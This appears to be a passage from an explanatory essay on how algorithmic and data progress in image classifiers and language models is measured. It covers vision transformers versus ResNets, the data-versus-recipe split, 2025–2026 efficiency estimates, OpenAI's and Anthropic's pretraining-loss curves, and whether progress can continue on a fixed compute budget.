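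Vision transformers are the best-known case of an architecture that appeared to win only at scale. When Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer in 2020, it did worse than comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after pretraining on about 300 million pictures. A convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn much of this from examples, which makes it less accurate when examples are scarce. Karpathy's miniature transformer also did worse than the 1989 convolutional design on 7,291 digits.

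But better training reduced the amount of data transformers needed to overtake convolutional networks. With its own training recipe, the transformer DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by half a point using only ImageNet's pictures. The original comparison had tested the architecture together with a recipe that did not suit a dataset of that size. A claim that one network needs more data than another therefore applies only to the recipes researchers have tried.

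Small speed contests have the same weakness as small datasets. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of improvements in a contest for small language models, warns that not all of them will carry over to larger scales. The Muon optimizer did carry over from that contest to much larger models. Only a series of larger runs can show which improvements keep their gain.

### Better data or better technique

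Most estimates of algorithmic progress in language models include gains from better training text. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress", since better algorithms and better data both reduce the computation needed for a given capability. ImageNet studies largely avoid mixing the two because everybody trains on the same images.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of model recipes and training data. They trained models using many combinations of public recipes and public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it most.

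At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer models a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain. The two hardly interacted, since the sum of one fixed amount for the data collection and another for the model recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. The interaction was much stronger in the retraining results on Karpathy's digits, where better methods and more data partly substituted for each other.

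The "model" gain still combines training technique (optimisers, starting weights and schedules) with architecture (activation functions and normalisation). Technique's share must therefore be smaller than 3.7, unless some of the other changes made performance worse.

Patel and Han doubt that their split holds for large models, because a large network can learn from mediocre text, while a small one has little capacity and benefits more from carefully selected text. They also argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made huge runs possible. As networks grow, gradients can explode and memory can run out. A method that prevents this may save no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. The compute-equivalent gain does not capture such a contribution at small scale, and it is undefined at scales where the old method fails.

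### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

A newer paper by Ho and other researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale of capability. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 4.6 months. The estimate is based on finished models, so it can include gains from training after pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. It does not separate the effect of technique from that of better data.

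Higher estimates of the rate of progress often measure something different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year, based on the models that reach each capability level with less training computation than any before them. These models come after another model has already reached that level, and their developers may learn from the earlier model's outputs. If they do, the later model's FLOP count leaves out computation that helped produce it, as with distillation in image classifiers.

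In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports a more direct measurement, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This is the same cross-entropy loss that image classifiers use, with the actual next token in place of the correct class.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for the AI evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

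That is a large change, but the chart plots it against dates instead of computation, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from larger runs, better text, new architectures or better training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot against training FLOP, and also mentions that developers can adjust how much code the training text contains. More code would lower this particular loss even if nothing else improved.

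The forum comment *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then within a few months fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and more computation. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that it should be the default explanation until a better one is found. It fits the sudden break well. If it is right, the slope after February 2026 partly reflects when OpenAI used its improvements, and is weak evidence of how fast researchers found them.

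There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and that the held-out sample is small. It also notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved a great deal.

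Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Pretraining loss therefore does not reflect one of the main recent advances in how developers train language models.

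Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their computation have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate computation for recent models, fits that rely on those estimates will make algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Kaplan has better information than outsiders for separating algorithms from computation, but a loss curve alone cannot separate training technique from better data.

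### Progress on a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow substantially if training runs stop growing, because teams would lose the gains that appear only at larger scales and would find it harder to discover the methods that produce them. Their results suggest that organisations with large computers have an advantage, which is in tension with Howard's claim that creativity matters more than hardware.

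Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for rapid progress through software alone, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those from a few months earlier rather than with one from 2012. Computation grows little in a few months, so little of the measured gain can come from scale.

With the made-up exponents from the start of this section, if computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, C^0.2 rises by about 7% in three months and by a factor of 22 in eleven years. A quarterly comparison would therefore overstate progress at fixed computation only slightly, while an eleven-year comparison could overstate it greatly. Davidson's argument is sound if companies do measure progress with quarterly comparisons, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle whether they do.

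It does not answer the other half of the objection, that researchers need computation to find new methods. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company whose total computation stopped growing could keep testing ideas at its current scale, but it would have to choose between more experiments and larger ones.

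For image classifiers this limit is much looser. A standard ImageNet run of ResNet-50 takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much computation as about 36 million of them. Researchers could test new recipes at ResNet-50's scale for a very long time without larger machines, but they may not keep finding improvements. Going from 300 epochs to 600 raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only half a point, and recipes tuned on 1.28 million photographs may not help a network trained on a billion.
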